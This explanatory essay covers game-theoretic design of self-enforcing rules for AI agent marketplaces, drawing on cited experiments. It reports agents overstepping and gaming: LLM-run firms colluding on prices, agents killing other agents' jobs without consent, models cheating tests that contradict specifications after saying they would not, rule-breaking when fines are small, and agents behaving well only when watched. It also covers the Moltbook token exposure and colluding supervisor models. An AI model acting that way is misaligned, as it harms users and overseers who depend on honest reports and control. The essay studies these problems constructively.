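# Designing self-enforcing rules for populations of autonomous AI agents

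## What self-enforcing rules are and why an outside enforcer is a weak point

A rule is self-enforcing when those it binds follow it, and act against anyone who breaks it, because doing so serves their own aims. Political economists use the idea to explain how constitutions, treaties and trading communities can last without a higher power to compel anyone. The same problem now arises among AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision, usually on behalf of the person or organisation that owns them. When agents with different owners meet on a shared platform, something has to keep them from cheating one another, using up shared resources or harming outsiders. The obvious enforcer is the operator, the company that runs the platform, but enforcement then depends on the operator's systems working and on the operator staying honest.

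*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025, where agents based on its Claude models bought and sold items for 69 employees. The agents haggled on the chat service Slack, and no human stepped in. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger agents sold for more and bought for less. In one simulated run a stronger agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another a weaker agent sold the same bike for $38. People with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage, and they rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as the others did.

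The participants were colleagues trading small items, and one company provided every agent. In an open market, strangers own the agents, some of those strangers want to cheat, and an owner who doesn't notice a bad deal can't complain about it.

### Some game theory

Game theorists call any situation a game if each participant's result depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because nobody does better by switching to the left while everyone else stays on the right. A rule is self-enforcing if following it and punishing those who break it together form an equilibrium.

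The standard model of a shared project is the public goods game. Suppose four agents hold 10 credits each and may pay any amount into a pot, which the platform doubles and splits equally. If all four pay in everything, each ends with 20. If one pays nothing and the others pay in everything, the pot of 30 doubles to 60 and everyone receives 15, so the agent that kept its 10 credits ends with 25. Each credit paid in returns only half a credit to the payer, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay, which leaves everyone with 10. Taking the benefit while others pay is called free-riding.

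A commons game has the same problem, except that participants take from a shared resource instead of contributing to one. Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground that starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left after each season doubles by the next, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each boat lands 5 tonnes a season, they can keep doing so indefinitely. A boat that lands 10 gains 5 tonnes now and leaves the ground 10 tonnes short next season, but all ten boats share that loss. If every crew takes 10 tonnes for this reason, they empty the ground in one season.

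Repetition can make cheating unprofitable. In a repeated game, the same participants meet again and remember how others behaved, so they can reward or punish past conduct. Suppose the other three agents respond to a holdout by never paying into the pot again. The holdout gained 5 credits by cheating and now loses 10 in every later round. Whether those losses outweigh the gain depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight an agent puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, the first lost round counts as 9 credits today and the second as 8.1, so cheating leaves the holdout worse off. At δ = 0.2, all the future losses together count as only 2.5 credits, so the holdout comes out ahead. A low δ can reflect impatience or a small chance that the same agents will meet again.

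Repetition also makes many equilibria possible, and some of them are bad, so a rule can be self-enforcing without being worth having. Universal free-riding remains an equilibrium however often the game repeats. Baronchelli cites a simulated market in which simple learning algorithms learned to charge above-competitive prices without communicating. The sellers avoided undercutting one another without any enforcer, and buyers paid more as a result.

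### Three ways to make a rule hold

Suppose no agent may use more than its share of a common computing budget. The platform's software can make a breach impossible by refusing any request above the quota. An outside enforcer, meaning a person, company or program separate from the agents, can check the accounts and fine or remove an agent that exceeds its share. Or the other agents can check the accounts themselves and stop dealing with that agent, because dealing with it is now likely to leave them worse off.

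Technical blocking is the best of these where it works. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested several people's agents filling a shared food cart or booking, and an agent often checked out before reading the other agents' messages. They reran failed episodes with a software check that refused checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request that had gone wrong, against 46% of reruns with no change. But it is harder for a program to tell whether a message is true than whether it is unread, and in the same environment more than half of the Claude teams' episodes contained at least one claim about a person that the speaker had no basis for.

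People have long enforced rules among themselves. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite the commercial revolution, before the regulatory state, when private traders relied on records of past behaviour and on clubs that could exclude cheats. Firms still rely on relational contracts, which are informal agreements that hold because each side values the future relationship. Hadfield and Koh doubt that these practices will carry over directly to AI agents. Relational contracts usually depend on the parties being able to pay each other, while developers tend to train agents toward narrow goals such as the number of customers served. Agents also lack the identity and registration systems that let people recognise whom they are dealing with.

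Real designs mix all three. A marketplace for agents would probably block unpaid orders in software, let the operator ban fraudsters, and leave buyers to avoid sellers with bad ratings. This mixture may be less sturdy than it looks, because the operator usually keeps both the ratings and the list of bans in its database.

### Who guards the guard

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people escape disorder by submitting to a sovereign strong enough to keep them all in awe. But nobody then holds the sovereign to the rules, and any outside enforcer has the same problem. A large customer can capture it, so that its operator goes easy on the agents that bring in the most fees. Agents can deceive it by behaving well whenever they detect monitoring, or overload it with more transactions than it can review. A court order, a bankruptcy or an attack can shut it down. Someone can also use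 false reports or stolen credentials to make it punish agents that followed the rules, which is worse than having no enforcer.

Adding a second enforcer to watch the first leaves open who watches the second. If both are AI models, the second may not even be an independent check on the first. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervisory models are built in the same way as the agents they supervise and so can share their biases, and that several supervisors can collude or fail together. The paper's argument is conceptual, without experiments, and its proposed remedy is to vary the sources of oversight and separate the supervisors' powers. Self-enforcement offers a different way out of the regress by making the enforcer depend on the agents it governs for something it needs, such as their fees or continued presence, which they withdraw when it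 misbehaves. Baronchelli also doubts that a single sovereign would emerge in practice, and considers it more likely that a few platforms would govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

Moltbook shows how a control layer can fail. It is a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, where agents post, vote and earn a reputation score called karma. *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz's account of its own investigation, reports that within days a misconfigured database gave anyone on the internet full access to the platform's data, including login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes such a token as, in effect, an agent's proof of identity. An outsider could have posted as any agent, including those with the highest karma. Wiz's researchers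 changed a live post to prove that they could, and concluded that the posts, votes and scores from the period were all open to question. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, notes that many of the agents ran on software with access to their owners' files and passwords, so an attacker's instructions hidden in a post could have reached those too.

Wiz documented the exposure but did not report that anyone had exploited it. With Wiz's help, the operator closed the last hole a little over three hours after the first contact. This favours having an operator, since the agents could not have repaired the database by watching each other. But the failure affected the agents' own means of enforcement as well as the operator's. Agents policing one another would have relied on karma and past posts, and an intruder could have forged both.

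### Well-behaved agents are not enough

AI developers put a great deal of effort into alignment, the work of making a model's behaviour accord with human values, but this doesn't solve the problem, except perhaps if it makes every agent trustworthy. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) explains why with a story. A hundred fishing boats head out before dawn, and a radio message tells them to turn back because there are whales nearby. Ninety do, some from conscience and some from fear of a fine. The other ten carry on and return that afternoon with a full catch, while the ninety sit at the quay with empty holds. Skippers who see this may be less willing to turn back next time.

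The ninety captains are as well aligned as anyone could ask, but their good conduct cost them a day's income and made money for the ten who behaved badly. Owners will notice this when they choose captains for next season. Bariach and Law think agents are worse placed than the captains because they have no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to keep them in line.

Even if no agent is a rogue, an agent aligned to its owner still serves that owner's interests. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such alignment cannot prevent conflict between agents whose owners want incompatible things. Paliskara and colleagues tested a similar situation. They compared a single coordinator agent that served everybody with teams in which each agent served one user, across 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a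 clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. The teams did worse in all four.

The computing budget was the most extreme case. Between four and sixteen researchers each asked an agent to finish a list of jobs overnight, and the budget could not cover them all. In one scenario the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the budget held 100 million. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Without messages they achieved 7%. Much of the trouble was that agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running some other models killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent several times a night, but nights with such interference usually scored higher than nights without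 it.

This only partly supports self-enforcing rules. These were largely failures of coordination, and threatening punishment does not help an agent that has not read its messages. The central coordinator also won, which seems to favor central control, but a coordinator needs every owner to hand their request to the same agent, and owners who distrust each other or use rival platforms may refuse. Shared instructions also sometimes did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook whoever they displaced. Giving every Opus 5 agent three standing instructions raised the team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. However, nobody in that clinic stood to gain by breaking the instructions, so the experiment does not show whether they would still work if an agent did.

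The models were somewhat weaker than the best of December 2026, but better models may not fix the problem on their own. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents competing for a limited resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they had. More capable agents could make the group's result worse when the resource was scarce, while overload almost vanished when it was plentiful. Another hazard is that many agents run on one model and react alike. In the traffic experiment of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led the agents to avoid the emptier road. In one set of mixed groups with a high share of agents, people averaged 44 minutes and agents averaged 80.

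### What a designer has to answer

The harbour can illustrate what a self-enforcing rule would need. Suppose the fleet wants the whale warning to hold next season without relying on a harbourmaster to enforce it.

1. Does compliance pay? Turning back has to leave a captain better off over the seasons than carrying on, once the others' response counts.
2. Is a breach recognisable? Perhaps the ten never heard the radio. If half the fleet believes that and half does not, the captains will not act together.
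3. Does punishing pay? A fish buyer who turns away the ten boats' catch loses a day's trade, and would rather some other buyer did it.
4. Can anyone abuse the machinery? A false whale sighting sends rivals home. So does a false accusation that gets them barred from the quay.
5. Who binds the operator? Whoever runs the radio and the quay can favour friends.
6. Who may change the rules? The ten boats would like a shorter list of protected species, and by next season there may be thirty of them.
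7. Whom do the rules protect? The whales own no boats. All hundred captains could agree to ignore the warnings and shun anyone who turned back, and that rule might enforce itself very well.

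## Checking whether keeping the rule pays each agent

A short calculation shows whether agents benefit from keeping a rule like the whale warning. On a platform where agents sell data-cleaning to one another, for example, the rule might be that sellers deliver what buyers have paid for. An honest seller earns v per period. It would gain an extra g by taking one large payment and delivering nothing. The other agents notice with probability q, and if they do, they never deal with that seller again.

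Honest work brings in v in every later period. Discounted by δ, this income is worth δv + δ²v + … = δv/(1−δ) today. A seller that cheats once collects g, then loses this future income with probability q and keeps it otherwise. Cheating therefore costs it qδv/(1−δ) on average, and compliance pays if

g ≤ qδv/(1−δ)

Let v = 2, g = 10 and δ = 0.9, which makes the future income worth 18. If the others notice every breach, the seller loses 18 by cheating to gain 10, so it complies. If they notice only half, the expected loss is 9, so it cheats. The expected loss equals the gain at a detection rate of 10/18, or about 56%. The same threshold applies to a seller that plans to cheat in every period until someone catches it, so a designer needn't test longer schemes separately.

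It is easy to overstate v, which should include only the income that the seller loses through exclusion. A seller that earns 2 per period but could earn 1 on a rival platform loses only 1 per period. Even with perfect detection, breaking the rule then gains the seller 10 and loses it only 9. A seller that can come back under a new name loses even less.

### Better detection and bonds

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the expected loss from 9 to 10.8, which is enough to deter cheating. But a more aggressive detector may also convict honest sellers, which can undo the benefit. Suppose the others wrongly expel an honest seller with a probability of 5% in each period. Its future income is then worth only 12.4, and it may lose that income even if it never cheats. At q = 0.6, the expected loss from cheating is only 6.8, so the seller cheats.

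The alternative is a bond, a deposit that the seller forfeits if the others catch it breaking the rule. At q = 0.5, a bond of 2 units raises the expected loss from 9 to 10, which is just enough for the rule to hold. The platform has to take the money promptly, because a forfeit of 2 units one period later is worth only 1.8 today, and the expected loss is then 9.9.

A bond of fixed size also stops deterring cheating as the seller's business grows. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose good record attracts business. As its business grows, the agent would lose more by cheating, but it could also steal more. If the data-cleaner's business doubles, so that v = 4 and g = 20, a bond of 2 gives an expected loss of 19, which is less than g, so the seller cheats. Their model avoids this problem by making the bond a fraction of the business handled. They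 also point out that bonds lock up money that honest sellers could have used elsewhere, so a bond large enough to deter cheating makes honest work less profitable and may reduce the effort sellers put into it.

### Whose payoffs count

The formula applies only if someone earns v and stands to lose it. A human shopkeeper obviously does. With an AI agent, that someone might be the instance (a single running copy of a model, which may end with its task), a longer-lived agent with its own memory and account, the owner, or the developer that trained the model.

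In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a cluster of small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because it has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish who was behind the copy that approved the connection.

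An instance that ends with its task has no later periods, so δ = 0, the right-hand side of the test is zero, and any gain from cheating makes it worthwhile. Much the same happens if an instance's record does not pass to its successor, which then earns v whatever the first instance did. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, and the protocol therefore does not rely on deterrence alone. For agents without memory, penalties such as rate limits contain the damage and alert the people responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, notes that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct, and that the effect may differ for a sub-agent created for a single task. Its sanctions apply to a registered record that can be traced to a person or company.

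Tying an agent's record to its owner puts future income at risk again, provided the penalty covers enough of the owner's agents. Suppose an owner runs a hundred sellers on the platform. If other agents shun only the seller that cheated, the owner loses about a hundredth of its income there and can probably send the customers to the remaining ninety-nine. If they shun all hundred, the owner loses all its income from the platform.

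But Arbel and colleagues argue that owners cannot foresee or watch every decision their agents make, so penalties should reach the agents too. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", owned by people and run by AI agents, that holds money and computing power in its own name. The agents would need those resources to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines. This assumes that the agents plan far enough ahead to protect a budget, and that they keep out other agents that would waste it.

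The developer probably has the longest future of all, since it earns from every copy, and it can change how every copy behaves. However, it doesn't collect g, and banning a whole model would punish many owners whose agents did nothing wrong. For most rules, it makes sense to run the test on the owner, counting everything the owner would lose, and then check separately that the agent behaves as if that loss mattered.

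### When the end is in sight

Even a seller with a lasting identity benefits from keeping the rule only if it has enough periods left to trade. In the example, with perfect detection, the loss of future honest income outweighs a gain of 10 from breaking the rule only if at least eight more periods remain.

If everyone knows when the market will close, buyers refuse to deal in any period. Nothing deters cheating in the last period, so buyers refuse to deal in it. With no business to lose in the last period, nothing deters cheating in the one before, so buyers refuse to deal then too, and the same applies to every earlier period. Game theorists call this backward induction.

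One remedy is to leave the end uncertain. If the market continues after each period with probability 0.9, no period is sure to be the last, and this probability can serve as δ. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repetition can sustain cooperation in equilibrium if the chance of another round is high enough. The proof uses grim trigger, in which cooperation stops for good once anybody defects. This was the response to the holdout in the shared-pot example.

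*SODE* (2026) notes that in experiments with people, cooperation often collapses as a known end approaches. Language models can keep cooperating when they don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma, which is in effect the shared-pot game with two players. Every game lasted fifteen rounds, but the models did not know this, and average cooperation stayed at around 90% through the last round.

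A platform cannot always hide when the interaction will end, because many tasks have a deadline. It can instead reduce g by holding payment until the buyer has checked the work, or demand a bond large enough to deter cheating even when the seller has no future income to lose. At q = 0.5 that bond would have to be 20, twice what the seller could gain by cheating.

### Fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether consequences change what agents do. They put language models in charge of two firms that could both make the same two products. In each round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms can raise their profits by dividing the market so that each has a near-monopoly on one product. In a 2024 experiment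 by Lin and colleagues, models learned to do this without exchanging messages.

The new experiment compared three regimes. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, the firms' written instructions banned collusion and warned that someone might be monitoring them. The third used a "governance graph", a public document listing the standings a firm can have (active, warned, fined, suspended) and the permitted moves between them, including ways back to good standing. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), presents such graphs as a general method of governing agents without relying on what happens inside the models.

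Two programs applied the graph. The Oracle, which contained no language model, compared the market's public figures with fixed thresholds to detect signs such as both firms changing their output in step, or each firm specialising in one product. The Controller then moved a firm to a new standing only along a path in the graph, and recorded the move in a permanent log. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Suspension stopped a firm's production for a fixed number of rounds. Before each round, both firms received a notice giving their standing, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

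Six pairings of models each played fifteen times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. Three pairings had the same model on both sides (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three were mixed. The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's sales became, compared with the equilibrium for firms acting independently.

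| | No rule | Written ban | Graph with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban alone did not reliably improve results, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93). The graph lowered the mean tier for all six pairings.

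Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base their design on a condition much like the one for the data-cleaner. The probability of a penalty, multiplied by its size, must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. The Controller sanctioned firms in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. If penalties had fully deterred collusion, it would rarely have needed to apply them. Either many firms stopped colluding only after paying a fine, or they kept colluding and paid, or the Oracle flagged innocent conduct.

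The design also leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. The notices included advice on how to comply, such as spreading production across both products, and no regime in the comparison gave firms this advice without the fines. The Oracle also monitored the same measures that determined the score, so a firm could have improved its tier by making a little of each product while still keeping total output low and prices high. Average profits did fall by 16%, but the fines account for part of that drop.

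The Oracle and the Controller enforce the rule from outside. The firms never punished each other, and without the two programs only the written rule would remain, which had achieved very little. The collusion was more likely to be self-enforcing than the rule was. The experiment therefore shows that consequences matter, at least for pairs of fairly small models, but not that the rule enforces itself.

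### Do language models respond to payoffs?

All of this arithmetic assumes that agents maximise their payoffs, but developers train language models to follow instructions and behave decently. A model may therefore keep or break a rule even when the other choice would give it a higher payoff.

Models can follow a rule even when breaking it would save money, but some comply less when told that the fine is small and an audit is unlikely. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the requirement firmly and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, though an agent that only minimized cost would have ignored the requirement. When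 Gemini 3 Flash was told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time even with the smaller fine and unlikely audit.

A penalty too small to pass the test can therefore be worse than no penalty, because it gives a model that would have obeyed a reason to compare the penalty with the gain from breaking the rule. But news of enforcement increased compliance in some models. When told that another company had paid a fine, Grok 4.1 Fast increased its compliance under weak enforcement from 8% to 92%.

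When Okamoto and colleagues combined a neutrally worded regulation, a small fine and a user pleading an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time, not even the steadier ones. After they added a standing instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked, only Qwen returned to 100% compliance.

A model also has no fixed δ that a designer could look up. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a questionnaire that measures patience through choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The models started out patient. Repeating the questions in the same conversation, with a remark that the model was under pressure, raised the measured discount rate 12.6-fold. For the least patient of the seven, that increase would cut the present value of a dollar due in a month from about 85 cents to about 31. If we treat these values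 as rough monthly δs, 0.85 would keep the data-cleaner honest under perfect detection, but 0.31 would be far too low. Ozer and Nti suspect that the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer, which would make the measured increase even less useful as a forecast.

They also gave the models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so that passing every test meant breaking the instructions. Two Claude models never cheated in this way, and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did. A note that a human auditor would review every change reduced cheating by Kimi K3 from 57 of 60 tasks to 26, and by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% of tasks to 75%, but had little or no effect on the other models that cheated. The note mentioned no penalty, so the experiment tested only half of the formula. Asking a model what it would do can't replace such tests, because GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected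 the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 86% of the real tasks.

The formula is a better guide to whether cooperation is possible at all. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, all six models except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected in one-off games. The groups achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperating in those games, and 59% when the same players met repeatedly. Changing δ, the chance of another round, between 0.7 and 0.9 made no difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with the formula. Defecting in that game gains 1 point now and, against grim trigger, loses 1 point in every later round, so cooperating does at least as well as defecting whenever δ is at least 0.5. All the values they tried were above that.

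Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did test a chance of continuing below the threshold, which is also 0.5 for their payoffs. They gave each round a 75% chance of being the last, leaving a 25% chance of another. Google's Gemini defected more, as the formula predicts, while OpenAI's model cooperated more. Both were small models that newer ones have long surpassed, but the split shows that the formula is a poor guide to how any particular model will behave.

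This check should be more useful for predicting which agents survive, because owners can switch to whichever agents earn most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the better-scoring models spread. In one-off games, this selection drove out the cooperative models. With repeated play, it raised the groups' share of the possible gain from 59% to 99%. Honest agents can keep following a rule that fails the check for a while, but their owners lose money as long as they do.

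Good dispositions still help, especially with behaviour that a rule cannot enforce. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) let agents agree on contracts that a program then enforced, in games where each player also chose a level of effort that the contract could not observe. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time, as the contracts required, but skimped on effort and reached the best joint result in only about 40% of games. Agents told to maximise the group's payoff reached it almost every time. Given neither instruction, four of the five models played simpler versions of these games as if only their own payoff mattered.

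That does not show that training can close the gap, because the unselfish agents were following a prompt, which an owner can replace. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single selfish agent can bring down a cooperative group while earning more than the others.

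## Writing rules so that all agents recognise the same breach

The test for whether an agent gains by complying depends on q, the probability that other agents notice a breach and stop dealing with the agent responsible. But they also have to agree that it was a breach. Suppose a data-cleaning seller returns a table in which 3% of the rows are duplicates, and every agent on the platform can open the file. One buyer calls this a breach because it needed the table for billing, while another would have accepted it without complaint. If only the first buyer stops buying, the seller loses one customer and may find it worthwhile to leave duplicates in again.

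Disagreement about whether a breach has occurred does more damage when punishment needs more agents. Suppose ten agents must all act together, and each independently recognises a given breach 95% of the time. All ten recognise it only about 60% of the time. If each recognises it 80% of the time, all ten do so only about 11% of the time. A rule therefore needs a common classification, which is a public method that gives every participant the same answer about whether an act is a breach.

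*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) shows how a common classification can support punishment where no enforcer exists. Its model is about law in general, with examples such as medieval merchants, but it fits a market of AI agents quite well.

### Two buyers and a seller

In the model, two buyers purchase from the same seller in every period and pay in advance. Let the price be P = 10, the value of the good to a buyer V = 15, and the seller's cost of honest delivery c = 4.9. For each buyer in each period, there is a probability θ = 0.2 that the seller has an opportunity to deliver something worthless and save the 4.9.

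No court or platform can fine the seller. All a buyer can do is refuse to buy for one period. If one buyer refuses, the seller loses a profit of 5.1 next period, which at δ = 0.9 counts as 4.59 today. Cutting the corner saved 4.9, so the seller does it anyway. If both buyers refuse, the seller loses 9.18, and honest delivery pays. In general, a boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join when

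δP/(1+δ) < c < 2δP/(1+2δ)

At δ = 0.9, this means a cost c between about 4.74 and 6.43. Below that range one buyer can deter the seller alone, and above it even both buyers together cannot.

The buyers can't meet to agree on a boycott, and each has its own private view of what counts as wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of a buyer that has moved to just-in-time manufacturing in a trade where delivery within ten days is normally acceptable. For this buyer, delivery on day nine may be a serious breach. Because neither the seller nor the other buyer can foresee such judgments, the seller can't avoid them and the other buyer doesn't know when to join a boycott.

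Hadfield and Weingast then add a public body that classifies acts as wrongful or not but has no power to punish. It could be a court, a merchants' guild or village elders. Everyone can consult its classifications, which will not exactly match either buyer's private view. Let r be the share of the wrongs a buyer cares about that the body also classifies as wrongful.

### Joining a boycott is easier than starting one

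Suppose buyer A has begun a boycott and announced which public classification it is following, and buyer B must decide whether to join. Even with no enforcement, B makes an average profit of 2 per period, because it pays 10 and receives a good worth 15 four times out of five. Joining costs B that 2, but the seller learns that both buyers will punish, and from the next period it stops committing acts that the public body classifies as wrongful. Wrongs had been costing B an average of 3 per period (0.2 × 15), so B now saves 3r per period.

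At δ = 0.9, a saving of 3r in every later period is worth 27r today. B joins if 27r is more than 2, so r has to exceed about 0.07. B would therefore accept a classification that missed more than nine-tenths of the wrongs B cares about. At δ = 0.5, the future savings are worth 3r today, and B needs an r of at least 0.67.

Buyer A has a harder decision than B. It boycotts for two periods, once alone and once with B, and at δ = 0.9 it gives up 3.8 by doing so. After deciding, A waits one period longer than B would for its savings, and it gets them only if B joins. If A assigns probability p to B joining, it starts the boycott only when r exceeds about 0.16/p. At δ = 0.5, A would give up 3 to gain at most 1.5, so it would not start under any classification.

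| Discount factor | Share of wrongs B needs covered to join | Share A needs to start, if sure B will join | Share A needs to start, if B is as likely as not to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 52% | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 44% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 67% | Impossible | Impossible |

At δ = 0.6, an existing boycott system could last, but neither buyer would start one. A market can therefore lack enforcement even though every buyer would take part in a boycott system that already existed.

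Once the system is running, a buyer joins each boycott because of what the others would infer if it didn't. The buyers' needs change, so neither can be certain that the public classification still suits the other. If B fails to boycott after a breach, A and the seller conclude that it no longer suits B. A then stops boycotting too, and the seller goes back to cutting corners. So even when A was the victim, B gives up 2 today to avoid losing 3r in every later period. In many other models, participants keep punishing because they would be punished themselves if they didn't. Hadfield and Weingast exclude this, partly because the buyers would still need a shared way of telling when punishment was due.

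Buyers in the model aren't allowed to make agreements, but AI agents can easily exchange messages, so a designer can get around the first mover's problem. The platform can collect pledges to boycott that take effect only when enough agents have signed. Every signatory is then in B's position, because nobody boycotts alone. The platform could also compensate whoever boycotts first. Having the operator punish early breaches itself probably won't help, because sellers learn nothing about what the buyers would do without that punishment.

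### What the model takes for granted

The result depends on everyone being able to see what the seller delivered. Many dealings between agents are private, and a buyer may not be able to show a faulty file without exposing its owner's data. The others then have to rely on the buyer's report. The model also assumes that a satisfied buyer never complains, which rules out a buyer that threatens an honest seller with a boycott to get a discount. A platform that has to deal with false accusations needs more than a clear definition of breach.

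Punishment in the model also works only if every punisher takes part. With two buyers, either can end enforcement by refusing to join, so neither can leave the punishing to the other. In a market with five hundred buyers, a boycott by four hundred might be enough, and each buyer would rather be among the hundred that keep trading.

Even if its assumptions hold, the model shows only that enforcement can last. A market where nobody ever boycotts is also in equilibrium, and Hadfield and Weingast do not explain how buyers come to choose one public classification over another.

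### When agents judge the same act differently

Hadfield and Weingast assume that all participants reach the same answer when they consult the public classification. Under that assumption, a buyer that doesn't boycott after a breach must have given up on the system. If participants sometimes disagree, the buyer may just have read the rule differently. Suppose each of the two buyers recognises a breach 80% of the time, independently of the other. After 32% of breaches, one buyer boycotts alone and could wrongly conclude that the other has given up on the system.

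The buyers could wait for several failed boycotts before giving up. Hadfield and Weingast think this might work but have not proved it, and somebody loses a period's trade in every failed boycott. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, they add that a system can tolerate much less ambiguity than any one participant could. A buyer must predict the classification, expect the other buyer and the seller to predict the same thing, and expect that they expect the same of it. Game theorists call such information common knowledge.

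Agents built on language models could disagree because they were trained differently, because their owners added different instructions, or by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Agents that run on the same model would probably agree more often, but they would also share its mistakes. They could all overlook the same breach or all shun the same innocent seller. A dishonest seller running on that model could also test shortcuts on a private copy until it found one that the copy classified as acceptable.

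A designer can measure disagreement before relying on a rule by having every model expected on the platform classify a few hundred deliveries under the draft. The deliveries should include plenty of borderline cases, and the models should have the sort of instructions that real owners would give. The designer then counts the cases in which all the models agree, and uses the rest to find which words to rewrite. Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this count because a group of accurate judges can still fail to act together, as with the ten agents at 95%.

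It is safer for a single body to publish one ruling on each disputed act than for each agent to classify the act itself. The Oracle in the simulated Cournot market similarly gave a single answer, but a program imposed the fines there, whereas in Hadfield and Weingast's model the participants punish breaches themselves. A published ruling works only if agents read it, so the platform could refuse to open a new order until the buyer has retrieved the current rulings on the seller.

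### Turning the model into drafting advice

Suppose the data-cleaning platform starts with this rule: "Sellers must deliver data of reasonable quality, as determined by the platform." Buyers can't predict what this covers, so they can't estimate r and have no reason to give up trade to defend the rule. A better version might read: "A delivery is a breach if it arrives after the deadline in the order, or if more than 1% of its rows fail the checks attached to the order."

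The new wording is general in two ways. It covers situations its author never imagined, because buyers attach their own checks. The just-in-time manufacturer can write in its unusual deadline, which turns a private judgment into one that the seller and other buyers can apply. The rule also protects every buyer whose help the boycott needs. Suppose the old rules had covered half of the wrongs that mattered to large buyers, but only 5% of those that mattered to small buyers. At δ = 0.9, small buyers need 7%, so they would stay out. If the boycott couldn't work without them, the large buyers would lose their protection too. A designer should therefore estimate r separately for each group of buyers, because an overall average can hide a group that will drop out.

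Hadfield and Weingast also argue that punishers need rules to stay stable for much longer than sellers. A seller can comply as long as the rule stays the same between its act and the judgment. A buyer who punishes gives up trade today in return for protection over many later periods. If there is a one-in-five chance each period that the operator will rewrite the rules and end that protection, the share that B needs at δ = 0.9 rises from 7% to 26%. The platform should number each version of its rules, announce changes well in advance and apply them only to orders placed afterwards. If a language model does the classifying, the platform also has to keep the model version and its instructions the same, because replacing the model could change what counts as a breach even if the wording of the rules stays the same.

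No list of rules will cover everything, so participants need an open process for new cases. Suppose a seller delivers on time and passes every check, but has filled in missing values with plausible inventions. The buyer should be able to present its evidence and explain why this counts as a breach, and the seller should be able to reply. The public body should then publish its reasons as well as its answer. Other buyers would learn very little from a verdict against one seller, but from a reason such as "Invented values count as failed rows unless the order permits estimates" they can tell how the next case will probably come out.

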